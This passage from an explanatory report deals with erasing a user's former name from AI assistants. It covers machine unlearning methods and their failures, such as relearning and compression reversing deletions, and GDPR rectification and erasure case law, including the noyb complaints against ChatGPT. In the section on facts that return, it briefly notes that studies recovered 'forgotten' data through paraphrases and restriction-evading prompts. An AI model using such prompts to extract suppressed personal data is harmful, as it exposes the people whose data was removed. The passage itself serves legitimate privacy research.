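SISA also seems poorly suited to large language models. Each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of the text, and answering a question would mean running all of them. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that SISA keeps its accuracy on simple tasks but needs to be supplemented with other methods on complex ones. The original design combines answers by majority vote, which works for sorting items into categories. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) needed new ways to combine them for most of its tasks, and it is not obvious how to combine the outputs of 20 models when the task is to write text, such as a letter.

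The method could be more useful for fine-tuning on a company's records. If a hospital sorted patient letters so that each patient's letters were all in one shard, it would need to retrain only one small part when a patient asked for deletion. But it would have to sort them this way before training.

### Training in reverse

Most methods for language models start from the finished model and change it a little. Ordinary training lowers a loss L, which is high when the model finds the training text unlikely. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set instead, with repeated small steps

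θ ← θ + η∇L_F(θ),

where θ stands for the weights and η sets the size of each step. The text becomes less likely with every step, but nothing in the formula says when to stop, and the model can end up writing nonsense. Developers therefore often add ordinary training on other data, which amounts to minimising

−L_F(θ) + λL_R(θ),

with λ setting how much weight to give the data the model should keep. Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, treats the unwanted answer as one that a user rejected, and its objective is bounded, which makes a collapse less likely. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) names gradient ascent and NPO as the usual choices. Other methods disturb the model's internal activity when the topic comes up, or reshape its output probabilities.

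Maini and colleagues introduced TOFU in 2024 to test such methods. It is the same set of invented authors that Ohrimenko used for stored memory. A model is fine-tuned on facts about these authors, and the method being tested must then remove some of those facts, called the forget set. Since the authors do not exist, the model cannot have learned about them elsewhere, and a second model fine-tuned without the forget set is a proper reference. TOFU compares the probabilities each model assigns to right and wrong answers, so a method scores well only if the two models behave alike. Yoon and colleagues criticise later studies that dropped the reference model and counted any failure to give the right answer as forgetting.

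Tiwary and colleagues recently compared eleven methods on TOFU. They tested whether each method could remove the model's knowledge of the chosen authors, preserve the rest of its knowledge, hide the removal from outsiders, and leave the company with evidence of the deletion. None passed all four tests. The table shows five of the methods.

| Method | Forgets | Keeps the rest | Hides the removal | Leaves evidence |
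|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | No | No | Partly | No |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary training (GradDiff) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| NPO | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| DPO, another preference method | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| RMU, which changes internal activity | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Seven of the eleven methods made the model forget what it was supposed to, but only DPO also preserved enough of the model's other knowledge to pass. However, DPO failed to hide the removal. This is a serious failure for someone with a deadname, because an outsider who notices the model behaving oddly about her may infer that she asked for something to be removed.

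### Facts that return

Several of these methods pass a test right after the deletion but fail once someone changes the question or the model. Yoon and colleagues cite studies that recovered supposedly forgotten content by using paraphrases, questions in another language or prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. A model might no longer answer "What was Petra Moss's former name?" but still give the name when someone asks for a bibliography in French.

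Further training can also bring an erased fact back, even if the new data do not contain it. This is a particular problem for companies that keep updating their models. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* identifies sentence structure as a hidden cause, so harmless text may revive a fact because its sentences are structured like those in which the model learned it.

The clearest explanation is for why compression can undo unlearning. Companies often compress a model by rounding its weights, which makes it cheaper to run. If unlearning changes a weight from 3.20 to 3.21 and the software then rounds it to the nearest whole number, it becomes 3, just as it would have before. Real models use a much smaller rounding step, but unlearning changes the weights by even less. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) puts the changes at about 10⁻⁶ per weight in Llama 3.1 8B and the 4-bit rounding step at about 8.4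 × 10⁻⁴, over 800 times larger. *QUAIL* (2026) found that more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same value before and after standard unlearning.

In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), models tested on the news articles in the MUSE benchmark kept about 13% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose after unlearning, and had about 54% after 4-bit compression. QUAIL reports recovery of more than 80% in some settings. *Forgetting That Sticks* found that knowledge returned with every gradient-based method it tested, but its measure of recovery rose by only 0.06 to 0.07, so the size of the effect varies a lot.

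Newer methods handle compression better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes one whose unlearning survived fairly well. After 4-bit compression, the model's score for remaining knowledge of the news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8, while its score for books fell from 30.9 to 25.5. *Forgetting That Sticks* proposes a minimum size for each change, so that rounding cannot undo it. This failure looks fixable, but a method that survives rounding may still fail after further training or with a new kind of question, and companies put the same model through all three.

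### Why success is hard to prove

The obvious way to check unlearning is to compare the model with one retrained without the data, but a company that could afford to retrain would not need unlearning. On TOFU, this reference model takes little compute to train because the forget set is part of a small fine-tuning set. For a fact from the original training data, there is usually no reference model.

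Asking a model questions cannot by itself show whether it holds a name, because it may refuse to give a name it still holds or guess one it never learned. Yoon and colleagues describe the same problem in benchmarks, where a properly retrained model can still give partly correct answers, while a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score for forgetting.

Tiwary and colleagues suggest that the company should measure how much less likely the forgotten text has become. For each token yₜ of an answer to the question x, they compare the original model p₀ with the unlearned model pᵤ and average the difference:

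G = average over t of [log p₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) − log pᵤ(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)].

If G is large for the text a user wanted forgotten and near zero for everything else, the company has evidence that it changed the model in the right place. Only the company can compute G, because the calculation requires both the original model and the changed one. A large G shows only that the old wording has become less likely, and a paraphrase may still bring out the fact.

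Their proposed remedy trains the model to widen this gap and then uses the gap to filter replies. On average, it improved the scores on all four tests, and forgetting came close to that of a retrained model. However, the system drafts each answer with the original weights, checks the gap, and rejects drafts that contain too much of the forgotten material. The company would therefore have to keep running the model that still contains the user's data. This could be a good way to stop a name from resurfacing, but it only suppresses the data, so it would not satisfy someone who wanted the data gone.

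Evidence about the procedure may be more convincing than evidence about the model's answers. With SISA, a company could show an auditor which shard held Dana's data and when it retrained that shard's model. The auditor would still have to trust that the list of documents was complete, but would not have to guess how the model might answer untested questions.

### Adapters that a company can delete

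Another way to avoid the problem is to keep personal data out of the shared weights from the beginning. The most common kind of adapter, called LoRA, leaves a large matrix W₀ as it is and adds the product of two narrow ones:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they contain 32,768 weights, about 0.2% as many. A company can therefore store a separate adapter for each user and load it when that user opens a chat.

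Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026), in *Separable Expert Architecture*, built a system of this kind at Microsoft AI. Each user has a folder of 2 to 5 megabytes containing a small adapter, settings that favour certain subject areas, and adjustments to reply style. The shared weights are never trained on user data, so deleting the folder removes everything the system learned about that person.

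Schneider and colleagues tested two small models with four invented users and checked whether replies without the personal folder matched those of a model that had never had one. The match was close enough in 82% of cases for one model and 89% for the other. The remaining differences must come from randomness in text generation, not from failed deletions, because both sides of the comparison used the same shared weights and no personal folder. Schneider and colleagues also conclude this. The pass rate depends heavily on the cutoff, ranging from 17% with the strictest setting to 99% with the loosest. The real assurance that deletion works comes from the system's design, and the test is mainly useful for catching a software error that keeps loading the folder.

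The design has drawbacks. Small adapters capture less about a user than full fine-tuning would, and the shared model cannot improve from what users teach it unless the company adds some other protection. Schneider and colleagues point out that a thief could obtain a person's profile by copying just one folder. They also say that the design cannot be added to a model that has already absorbed users' data. Deleting Dana's adapter would not remove a name that the shared model had learned from the web or from her earlier chats.

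It would also delete too much if she wanted to remove only "Daniel", because her writing style and other preferences are in the same folder. The company could train a new adapter on her remaining data, which should take little compute for one person and would count as exact unlearning. But when many users share an adapter, retraining it for every deletion request is often impractical, according to *U-CAN* (2026), which studies recommendation systems.

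To retrain Dana's own adapter, the company has to keep the chats the adapter was trained on and find every one that mentions the old name. It has to make the adapter again when it replaces the shared model, and a single missed chat could bring back the name "Daniel". An adapter may be worth this trouble for a writing style, which is hard to describe in words. For a name, a one-line note works at least as well, and Dana can read and correct it herself.

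## The legal right to have personal data corrected

Dana can correct a note herself if the assistant shows it to her. If the old name is somewhere she can't reach, or comes back after she has corrected it, only the company can fix the problem. In the European Union she can legally require it to do so under the right to rectification in the GDPR, in full *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). She would make the request to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process her data.

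No court or regulator seems to have ruled on rectifying personal data in an AI assistant's memory. The closest judgments concern gender entries in government registers, and the best-known complaints about chatbots concern information a model made up. The discussion of Dana below therefore argues by analogy from related cases.

### What the GDPR requires

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR sets out the general principle that personal data must be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". The controller must take every reasonable step to erase or rectify data that are inaccurate for the purposes it uses them for. The words "where necessary" mean that a controller does not have to update a purely historical record. The ICO, the UK regulator, gives the example of a record that someone used to live in London.

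A controller must correct errors in personal data even if nobody complains. Thomas Helbing's *Accuracy (Article 5(1)(d) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, describes this duty as proactive. If a user tells a company's assistant "My name is Dana now", the company arguably has all it needs to correct the name without a formal request.

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them rectified "without undue delay" and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own. The right to completion suits disputed facts, such as a diagnosis that a user rejects. Under Article 12, the controller normally has one month to tell the person what it has done, and can take two more months if the request is complex.

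While the controller checks a fact that Dana disputes, she can demand under Article 18 that it restrict its use of the data. The controller may still store the fact but, with a few exceptions such as legal claims, may not use it without her consent. It must tell her before it lifts the restriction. This amounts to legally required suppression, and it could help Dana more than the eventual correction if she is sending out job applications this week.

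Article 19 requires the controller to pass the correction on to each recipient to whom it has disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It must also name those recipients if Dana asks. If an assistant had given "Daniel" to a booking service, the company would probably have to notify that service. The article seems much less useful for copies that Dana spread herself. If she pasted her old memories into Gemini, she made the disclosure, so she would have to ask Google separately for a correction.

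### The refugee whom Hungary registered as female

The leading case on identity and accuracy is Deldits, a fictitious name that the Court of Justice of the European Union gave to a dispute from Hungary. According to the Court's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), an Iranian national known as VP obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014 because of his transgender identity. Medical certificates from specialists in psychiatry and gynaecology stated that he was born female and that his gender identity was male. Hungary accepted him on that basis but then registered him as female.

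In 2022, VP used the same certificates to request a correction under the GDPR. The asylum authority refused because he had not proved he had undergone gender reassignment surgery. He went to court in Budapest, where the judges noted that Hungarian law had no procedure for recognising a transgender person's gender. They asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required the authority to correct such an entry, and whether the authority could demand evidence of surgery.

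The Court ruled in March 2025 that a national authority must rectify inaccurate gender data in a public register. It left the Hungarian court to decide whether VP's entry was inaccurate, given the authority's purpose in collecting it. But it strongly hinted that if the purpose was to identify him, the entry would appear to refer to his lived gender identity, not the one assigned at birth. Hungary also could not use its lack of a gender recognition procedure to limit the right to rectification.

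The Court held that the authority may ask for "relevant and sufficient evidence" that it can reasonably require to establish the error, but may never demand evidence of surgery. The extracts in *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), give two of the reasons. A state can restrict the right only through legislation, and the demand for evidence of surgery was an administrative practice. The practice also undermined the essence of the fundamental rights to the integrity of the person and to respect for private life. The Court added that the demand was unnecessary in any case, since a medical certificate, including a psychiatric diagnosis, may be enough.

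The judgment does not establish that a person's word is enough, because VP had certificates and the Court did not have to consider someone who had none.

Dana's case also differs from VP's because VP's entry was wrong from the first day, whereas Dana did go by "Daniel" when the assistant saved it. The official summary in EUR-Lex's *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025) describes VP's data as "incorrect from the time of inclusion in a public register". International Law Observer likewise reads the judgment as requiring authorities to record the gender a person lives in at the time of registration. Unless Dana says the name was never hers, she must rely on the part of Article 5(1)(d) that requires data to be kept up to date. The text supports her, but Deldits did not test that part.

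### Two related judgments

Sometimes it is better to ask whether the company needed the fact at all. In the Mousse case of January 2025, an association challenged the French rail company SNCF Connect for making customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying a ticket online (Court of Justice of the European Union, *GDPR and rail transport*, 2025). The company used customers' titles to personalise its messages.

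The Court held that this was not necessary for selling someone a ticket. According to FRA's *CJEU Case C-394/23 / Judgment*, the company's legitimate interests could not justify it either if the company had not told customers of those interests when it collected the data, if it went beyond what was strictly necessary, or if the customers' rights outweighed its interests, in particular because of a risk of discrimination. An assistant that guesses a user's gender to adjust its tone could face the same objection, in which case the user would not need to prove the guess wrong.

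The second judgment came in March 2026 and rests on different law. A Bulgarian woman whose birth record describes her as male lives in Italy, where she has begun hormone therapy. Bulgarian courts refused to change her record because national law, as their supreme court interpreted it, treated sex as purely biological. In *Member State legislation which does not permit the amendment of the gender* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU law forbids such a ban for citizens who have used their right to move to another member state. When a person's documents don't match her lived gender, she may have to dispel doubts about her identity at borders, at identity checks and at work.

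*CJEU* (2026), a summary by the European Association of Private International Law (EAPIL), notes that the ruling in case C-43/24 covers first names, patronymics and family names as well as sex. In that respect, it is closer to Dana's problem than Deldits is. But it binds states and their civil registers and depends on free movement, so it gives her no claim against the company behind an assistant. The ruling's description of the harm is still useful to her, because she would have to give much the same explanations to a recruiter who received an application from "Daniel".

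### The Hungarian court that found no error

A later case in Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, shows how much a controller can gain by defining an entry's purpose narrowly. *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register* (Szabó, 2026) describes the case. A woman asked the authorities to change her "sex" entry in the national register of personal data and addresses from male to female. Relying on Article 16 and Deldits, she argued that the register records "sex", not "sex at birth", and that the entry was inaccurate because she lives and presents as a woman.

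She lost in the lower court and again in the Kúria, which reasoned as follows:

1. The register is secondary and takes its "sex" entry directly from the birth registry.
2. Under Hungarian law, the birth registry records sex at birth, which the law defines biologically.
3. If the two registers differed, this would undermine legal certainty and the authenticity of public records.
4. The register therefore does not record lived gender at all, and an entry cannot be inaccurate about something it does not record.
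5. Article 16 cannot force an authority to add a new category of data, or give an existing one a new meaning, without a basis in legislation.

The Kúria distinguished Deldits on the ground that the asylum register was a primary identity register, while this one only mirrors another.

Szabó argues that the Kúria confused the source of an entry with its purpose. The birth registry records a historical fact, but officials use the personal data register to identify people today. He also points out that Hungarian law allows updates to this register after a valid request for rectification, so the birth registry cannot be its only permissible source. He thinks two registers give a state little legal certainty if they match each other but not reality. The state could record "sex at birth" in one and current sex or gender in the other.

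Szabó heads the legal aid service of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and advised the claimant's lawyer, so he is not a neutral observer. The decisions were not public when he wrote, so his summary of the reasoning comes from the losing side. He says the case will go to the Hungarian Constitutional Court, and that later steps could include the European Court of Human Rights and a complaint by the European Commission against Hungary.

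Even on his account, the Kúria's argument is not absurd. Under Deldits, accuracy depends on the data's purpose, which the national court determines, and a register could exist just to repeat what a birth certificate states. The weak step is from premises 1 and 2 to premise 4. If a shop copies a customer's address from an old invoice and uses it to send parcels, the address has to be right today. Accuracy likewise depends on how officials use the register, and Szabó's description of that use seems more plausible than the Kúria's. If the Kúria were right, a controller could make almost any stale entry accurate by describing it as a copy of an older record.

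### Is Dana entitled to a correction?

The case for Dana has five steps:

1. The entry "User's name is Daniel" is personal data about her.
2. The company that runs the assistant is the controller.
3. The company keeps the entry in order to help her now.
4. For that purpose, the accurate name is the one she uses now.
5. The company must therefore correct the entry without undue delay, and can ask for little proof.

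Few people would dispute that an identity fact in an assistant's memory is personal data, and regulators have started to treat assistant memory this way. In 2026, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) published a guide to AI agents, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Inside Privacy's article on the guide, *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*, reports that the rights of access, rectification and erasure can extend to an agent's memories and logs.

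The second step holds for a personal account, because the company decides what the assistant saves and how it uses it. On a work account, the employer may be the controller and the AI company only its supplier. Dana would then have to send her request to her employer.

According to OpenAI's description of memory, its system rewrites a note about a trip once the trip is over, which supports the third step. A company that updates notes to keep its advice current would struggle to argue that it keeps a name only as a historical record.

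The fourth step holds for greetings, signatures and cover letters, but not for every use. If the company needs the name on a payment card to process a subscription, "Daniel" may be accurate for that purpose until the bank issues a new card. The company could lawfully keep the old name in the billing record, as long as the assistant doesn't use it to address her.

Under Deldits, a controller may ask only for proof it can reasonably require. VP's certificates concerned an official register that a state relies on. Much less depends on what an assistant calls its user, and companies generally don't ask for evidence when someone first types in a name. A company would therefore find it hard to justify demanding a court order before changing the name its assistant uses.

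A company could still reply that the entry is accurate because it records what Dana once told the assistant. This argument has some merit, since the law allows for historical records. The company could also use the Kúria's reasoning to argue that the memory summary is a secondary register and the chat history is the primary one, so the summary is accurate whenever it matches the chats.

The problem with this reply is that the assistant signs her letters with the name in the entry. Under the European court's test, accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, so a company cannot use a name as current and defend it as historical.

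| | Asylum register in Deldits | Register in the Kúria case | Assistant's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Gender | Sex | Name |
| Origin of the entry | The authority's own registration | The birth registry | An old chat |
| Purpose | Probably to identify the person | To mirror the birth record (Kúria), or to identify people today (Szabó) | To help the user now |
| Outcome | The authority must correct it if it is inaccurate | No inaccuracy, so no correction | No ruling |

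The objection is stronger for the chat history. Dana's message "I'm Daniel" is a record of what she typed, and Article 16 probably doesn't entitle her to have the company rewrite it. But if the assistant searches old chats to find out what to call her, the company is using the message for a purpose for which it is now inaccurate. A sensible reading is that the company may keep the message but must stop the assistant from treating it as current, for example by adding a note that overrides it. To have the message deleted, she has to rely on the right to erasure, which has its own conditions and exceptions.

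A right to correction also doesn't help Dana much with copies she can't find. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) warn that people may be unable to use their rights, including rectification, when a system lacks accessible data traces or an effective interface. Jarin and colleagues' audit suggests this is a real obstacle, since the memory pages left out many facts the assistants could still state. Dana could first request access to her data, then ask for every copy this turned up to be corrected.

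Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which oversees many large technology companies for the whole EU, has begun to look at assistants of this kind. On 4 December 2026, it announced in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their agents could reach. That should keep some bank letters addressed to "Daniel" out of the training data for future models. The statement covers only training, but the DPC says it will keep examining other issues with agents.

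### The complaints against ChatGPT

The complaints that come closest to testing Article 16 on AI are from noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna. It filed the first in April 2024 on behalf of an unnamed public figure, after ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for him. Max Schrems, the lawyer who founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune that he was that person (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024). According to the complaint, OpenAI told him that it could not stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date, and did not disclose what data the date came from.

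OpenAI said it could block data on certain prompts but could not correct it, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). It also argued that blocking would hold back other information about Schrems, limiting its freedom to inform and the public's right to know about a public figure. noyb replied that hiding false information is not the same as correcting it, because the GDPR applies to data a company processes internally as well as data it shows to others.

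The second complaint is about a far more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. When he complained, OpenAI sent a template reply, according to the complaint noyb (2025) filed with the Norwegian authority.

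noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it would give accurate results about him. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data, and suggested a fine. By then ChatGPT had started searching the web for questions about people and no longer told the story. noyb argues that the false data may still be in the model.

Both cases ended up in Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. noyb had tried to prevent this in the Norwegian complaint, arguing that the Dublin office mostly does sales work and that OpenAI makes the real decisions in the United States. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian authority first attempted conciliation in the Schrems case, and that the Irish authority passed the case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The case list in noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* shows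 the Schrems case still pending about two years and five months after filing. noyb's page on Holmen's case shows it pending after a year and eight months, in late November 2026.

It isn't obvious that noyb should win on every point. Holmen's story was probably not in any training text. The model composed it, so there may be no false record to correct, only a tendency to produce one. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen asks whether an invented statement is personal data at all, and suggests that the answer depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. Holmen's story seems to qualify easily as personal data under that test, given the real details in it. Fine-tuning may also be a poor remedy. In Shi's experiments, training a model on one new fact spoiled many of its answers about other people.

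Dana's saved memory raises none of these difficulties, because it is a line of text about a real person that the company can find and change. OpenAI's defence that it can't correct a fact would fail there. The defence might succeed if "Daniel" were stored in the model's weights, because Article 5(1)(d) requires only reasonable steps.

But a decision on noyb's other argument could greatly affect memory. If hiding a fact does not count as correcting it, an option such as "Don't mention this again" would not meet a request for rectification, and the company would have to change the entry even if the assistant never used it again.

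### The United Kingdom and California

The UK kept its own version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* when it left the EU, and Article 16 has the same wording in both. But British courts do not have to follow Deldits and the other recent EU judgments, though they may take them into account. A British Dana would rely more on the ICO. In its guidance, the ICO tells organisations to put more effort into checking a fact when its accuracy matters more. It also recommends that they stop using disputed data while they check, even if the person hasn't asked for this. If an organisation decides that the data are accurate, it should tell the person why and how to complain.

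The California Consumer Privacy Act gives California residents a right to correct their personal data. Voters added this right in 2020, and it took effect in 2023. As under the GDPR, accuracy is assessed with regard to the purposes of the processing, so Dana could make the same argument about what the entry is for. The duty is somewhat weaker, because a business only has to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to correct the data. It has 45 days to respond and can extend that once by another 45.

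California's regulations are more specific than the GDPR about disputes over accuracy. A business may refuse to correct data that is more likely than not accurate, based on the totality of the circumstances. It can ask for documents only if it needs them to decide. Dana's own statement is the most natural evidence in her case, since she was also the only source of the old name.

A business in California may delete disputed data instead of correcting it if deletion does not harm the person or if the person agrees. This is convenient for most errors, but after an old name is deleted, the assistant may pick it up again from a past chat. Someone who has changed their name would therefore have good reason to insist on a correction.

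A person in California would have fewer ways to enforce the right to correction than a person in Europe. Under the GDPR, people can take a controller to court themselves, as VP did, although the Court of Justice ruled nearly three years after his request and his case then had to go back to Budapest. California's act lets individuals sue over certain data breaches but not over a refused correction. They could complain to the state's privacy agency or its attorney general, who would decide whether to act.

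## The legal right to have personal data erased

A correction changes what Dana's assistant calls her, but it probably doesn't oblige the company to delete her old messages. To have them deleted, she has to rely on the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR, often called the right to be forgotten. This right has more conditions than the right to rectification, which requires only that a fact be inaccurate. A company has to erase a fact only if the person has one of six grounds for asking and none of five exceptions applies.

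No court seems to have applied Article 17 of the GDPR to an assistant's memory yet, so anyone applying it to saved notes and chats has to reason from the general rules. Regulators and scholars have written much more about models' weights, although a person's old name is more likely to be in a note.

### Grounds and exceptions

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. According to the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), a person can demand erasure in any of these cases:

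1. The organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected or used them.
2. The person withdraws consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis.
3. The person successfully objects to the processing, or objects to direct marketing.
4. The organisation processed the data unlawfully.
5. EU or national law requires the organisation to erase the data.
6. The organisation collected the data while offering an online service to a child, on the basis of consent.

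The organisation can refuse if it needs the data to exercise freedom of expression and information, to meet a legal obligation or carry out a public task under EU or national law, or for public health, archiving, research, statistics or legal claims.

The ground Dana can use depends partly on the legal basis the company chose for its memory feature. If it relies on her consent, she can withdraw it. If it relies on "legitimate interests", which allows processing without consent when the company's reasons outweigh the person's, she can object because of her particular situation. The company then has to show compelling reasons to continue. If it treats memory as part of its contract with her, she can do neither and has to argue that the company no longer needs the name. That argument looks strong for a note whose only purpose is to help her, because the company would struggle to explain why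 it needs "Daniel" to serve a user who doesn't want it to have the name.

A user who mentioned a diagnosis or a religion usually has a stronger claim to erasure, because the GDPR forbids processing such data without a special justification, such as explicit consent. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), guidance from the French data protection authority, gives unjustified storage of sensitive data as an example of when a person can demand deletion. Names are not a protected category, but a record that links two names might reveal information that is protected.

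| Store | Dana's best argument | Likeliest reason to refuse or delay | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | The company doesn't need an old name to help her | None that seems strong | Erase it |
| Memory summary | The same | The summary also holds facts she wants to keep | Rewrite it without the name |
| Chat history | She no longer wants the service to keep the chat | A legal claim that requires the chat | Erase it |
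| Log of deleted memories | The name is gone from the service itself | The company still needs the log for security or debugging | Erase it after a short, stated period |
| Backup | The same as for the original | Changing part of a backup can damage it | Let it expire, and never restore the name from it |

Security and debugging are not among the five exceptions, so a company that keeps logs for these purposes has to argue that it still needs the data, which gets harder over time. OpenAI keeps logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, close to the one month the GDPR normally allows for answering a request.

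The EDPB accepts that deleting single items from a backup may be unwise, because an organisation needs an intact copy to recover from an attack. The organisation should then keep a record of erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the backup. This record should identify each deleted entry by a number, so that the record itself doesn't preserve the name.

Ohrimenko's strict definition of erasure requires deleting everything the model wrote with the old name in its prompt. The legal duty is different. Article 17 covers data about a person, so a request to erase "Daniel" would not require the company to delete a soup recipe just because the name was in the prompt. But deleting only the text that contains the name would not be enough, since a reply that lets someone work out the erased fact can also be personal data.

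The right to erasure isn't limited to Dana's own account either. If her brother's assistant has saved "Daniel", that note is about her too. But the company may be unable to tell which Daniel it refers to, and her brother may have his own reasons for keeping it. The company might also cite CNIL's view that a provider isn't responsible for personal data in an answer if the model inferred them from the user's prompt. That defence seems weak when the company's own software put the saved note into the prompt.

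### Does hiding a fact count as erasing it?

Stopping an assistant from mentioning a fact, through an option such as "Don't mention this again", does not seem to count as erasure under the GDPR. The regulation's definition of processing includes storage, so a company that keeps a name but stops its assistant from saying it is still processing that name. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) criticises organisations that treat closing an account as erasure while keeping the account data internally. It also found that some organisations had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which it says would not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion.

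Organisations often anonymise data instead of deleting them, which can work if nobody can link the result to a person any more. Anonymisation is poorly suited to an assistant's memory. If the stored fact is only the name "Daniel", replacing it with random characters removes it. But removing the name from "Daniel has ulcerative colitis" achieves very little if the note stays in Dana's account, because the account still identifies her.

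Hiding data still has a legal role as a temporary measure. The EDPB suggests that a company restrict processing of the data under Article 18 while it decides on an erasure request, as it would while checking a disputed fact.

### What regulators found in 2025

The EDPB's review is the broadest account of how organisations handle these requests. During 2025, 32 authorities examined organisations in their own countries, nine through formal investigations and the rest through fact-finding exercises. They contacted 7,943 organisations and processed answers from 764, including 431 public bodies and 325 private ones. Almost two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average", and a few rated it high.

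They reported seven recurring problems:

- **Procedures:** Seventeen authorities found organisations with no procedure for erasure requests, or one that was incomplete or rarely reviewed.
- **Training:** Staff often didn't recognise a request or know what to do with it.
- **Information:** Thirteen authorities found that people learned too little about the right or how to use it.
- **Exceptions:** More than a dozen reported difficulties, including organisations that applied an exception automatically without looking at the case.
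- **Retention periods:** Some organisations did not know how long they needed to keep which data. One applied its longest period to everything.
- **Backups:** Half of the authorities had concerns, often because an organisation just waited for its next backup to overwrite the old one.
- **Anonymisation:** Several found organisations using methods too weak to replace deletion.

Some organisations couldn't find all the data a request covered, and one assumed that personal data in emails were exempt. Both problems would matter for an assistant that reads a user's inbox and writes summaries of it.

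The review is weak evidence about AI companies. Public administration was the largest sector, technology companies made up a small part of the sample, and most of the organisations had not received a single erasure request in the previous two years. Taking part was often voluntary, so the worst offenders may have stayed out. Larger organisations tended to have better procedures, so a company with hundreds of millions of users might be expected to do better. However, Jarin and colleagues found that ChatGPT still gave deleted facts after 48 hours, which suggests that a clear deletion procedure isn't enough if the system has copies the procedure doesn't reach.

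### When a model counts as personal data

A person can demand erasure from a model only if the model contains personal data about them. In 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB whether a finished model always falls outside the definition of personal data, even if the developer trained it on such data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered that it doesn't. Authorities have to decide case by case, and they may treat a model as anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

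- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, and
- that someone could obtain such data by asking the model questions, whether deliberately or by accident.

They have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. This test is hard for a general chatbot to pass. If a model can output the former name of a novelist like Petra Moss because it learned it from old reviews, the model as a whole would seem to fail. That doesn't show that it also holds Dana's old name, which may have occurred in only a few chats. If a company can neither find a person's data in its model nor rule out that the model contains them, CNIL recommends telling the person that the model may have memorised some.

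The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the use of a model if that use involves no personal data, even if the developer trained the model unlawfully. A company therefore has a strong incentive to argue that its model is anonymous.

### Can Dana demand that a company retrain its model?

Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, a literature survey from Karlstad University in Sweden, describe a direct conflict on this point. They quote Juliussen, Rui and Johansen, whose *Algorithms that forget* (2023) holds that Article 17 can require retraining. The argument is short:

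1. Article 17 entitles people to have their data erased from a model.
2. Full retraining is the only method of unlearning with a theoretically proven guarantee.
3. A request for full retraining therefore has a legal basis in Article 17.

In its 2024 guidance, CNIL tells companies to consider retraining a model unless this would be disproportionate to their own rights, in particular the freedom to conduct a business. Proportionality depends mainly on how sensitive the data are and how much harm the model could do by revealing them. In the 2026 version quoted by Graßhoff and colleagues, CNIL favours companies more, stating that a request for erasure "may in principle be rejected" because retraining costs so much.

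The wording of Article 17 supports Juliussen and colleagues. Cost is not one of its five exceptions. The article does mention cost in a company's duty to inform others about an erasure, so the lawmakers evidently could have put a cost limit on the main duty but did not. CNIL's position relies instead on the GDPR's preamble, which states that data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against others, including the freedom to run a business.

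The second step of the argument is also too strong. A company that trained its model in shards, or kept each user's data in a separate adapter, could erase data with much less computing than full retraining and an equally firm guarantee. This weakens the case for full retraining specifically, but also the company's argument that erasure is too expensive, since part of the expense comes from how the company chose to build the model.

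CNIL suggests that companies collect requests and retrain periodically, within the GDPR's three-month limit for complex requests. If a training run costs €50 million, retraining every three months would cost €200 million a year. That is €20 million per request if ten people ask in a year, or €2,000 if 100,000 do. A proportionality test based on cost therefore seems to make one person's right depend on how many other people use theirs, which is hard to justify.

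Courts will probably take a position closer to CNIL's, because the alternative would let anyone force a company to repeat its most expensive process. CNIL's factors still leave room for exceptions. If a model output the new address of a woman hiding from an abuser, the danger to her could justify great expense, but a first name that nobody can get the model to produce would not justify it.

### Other obstacles

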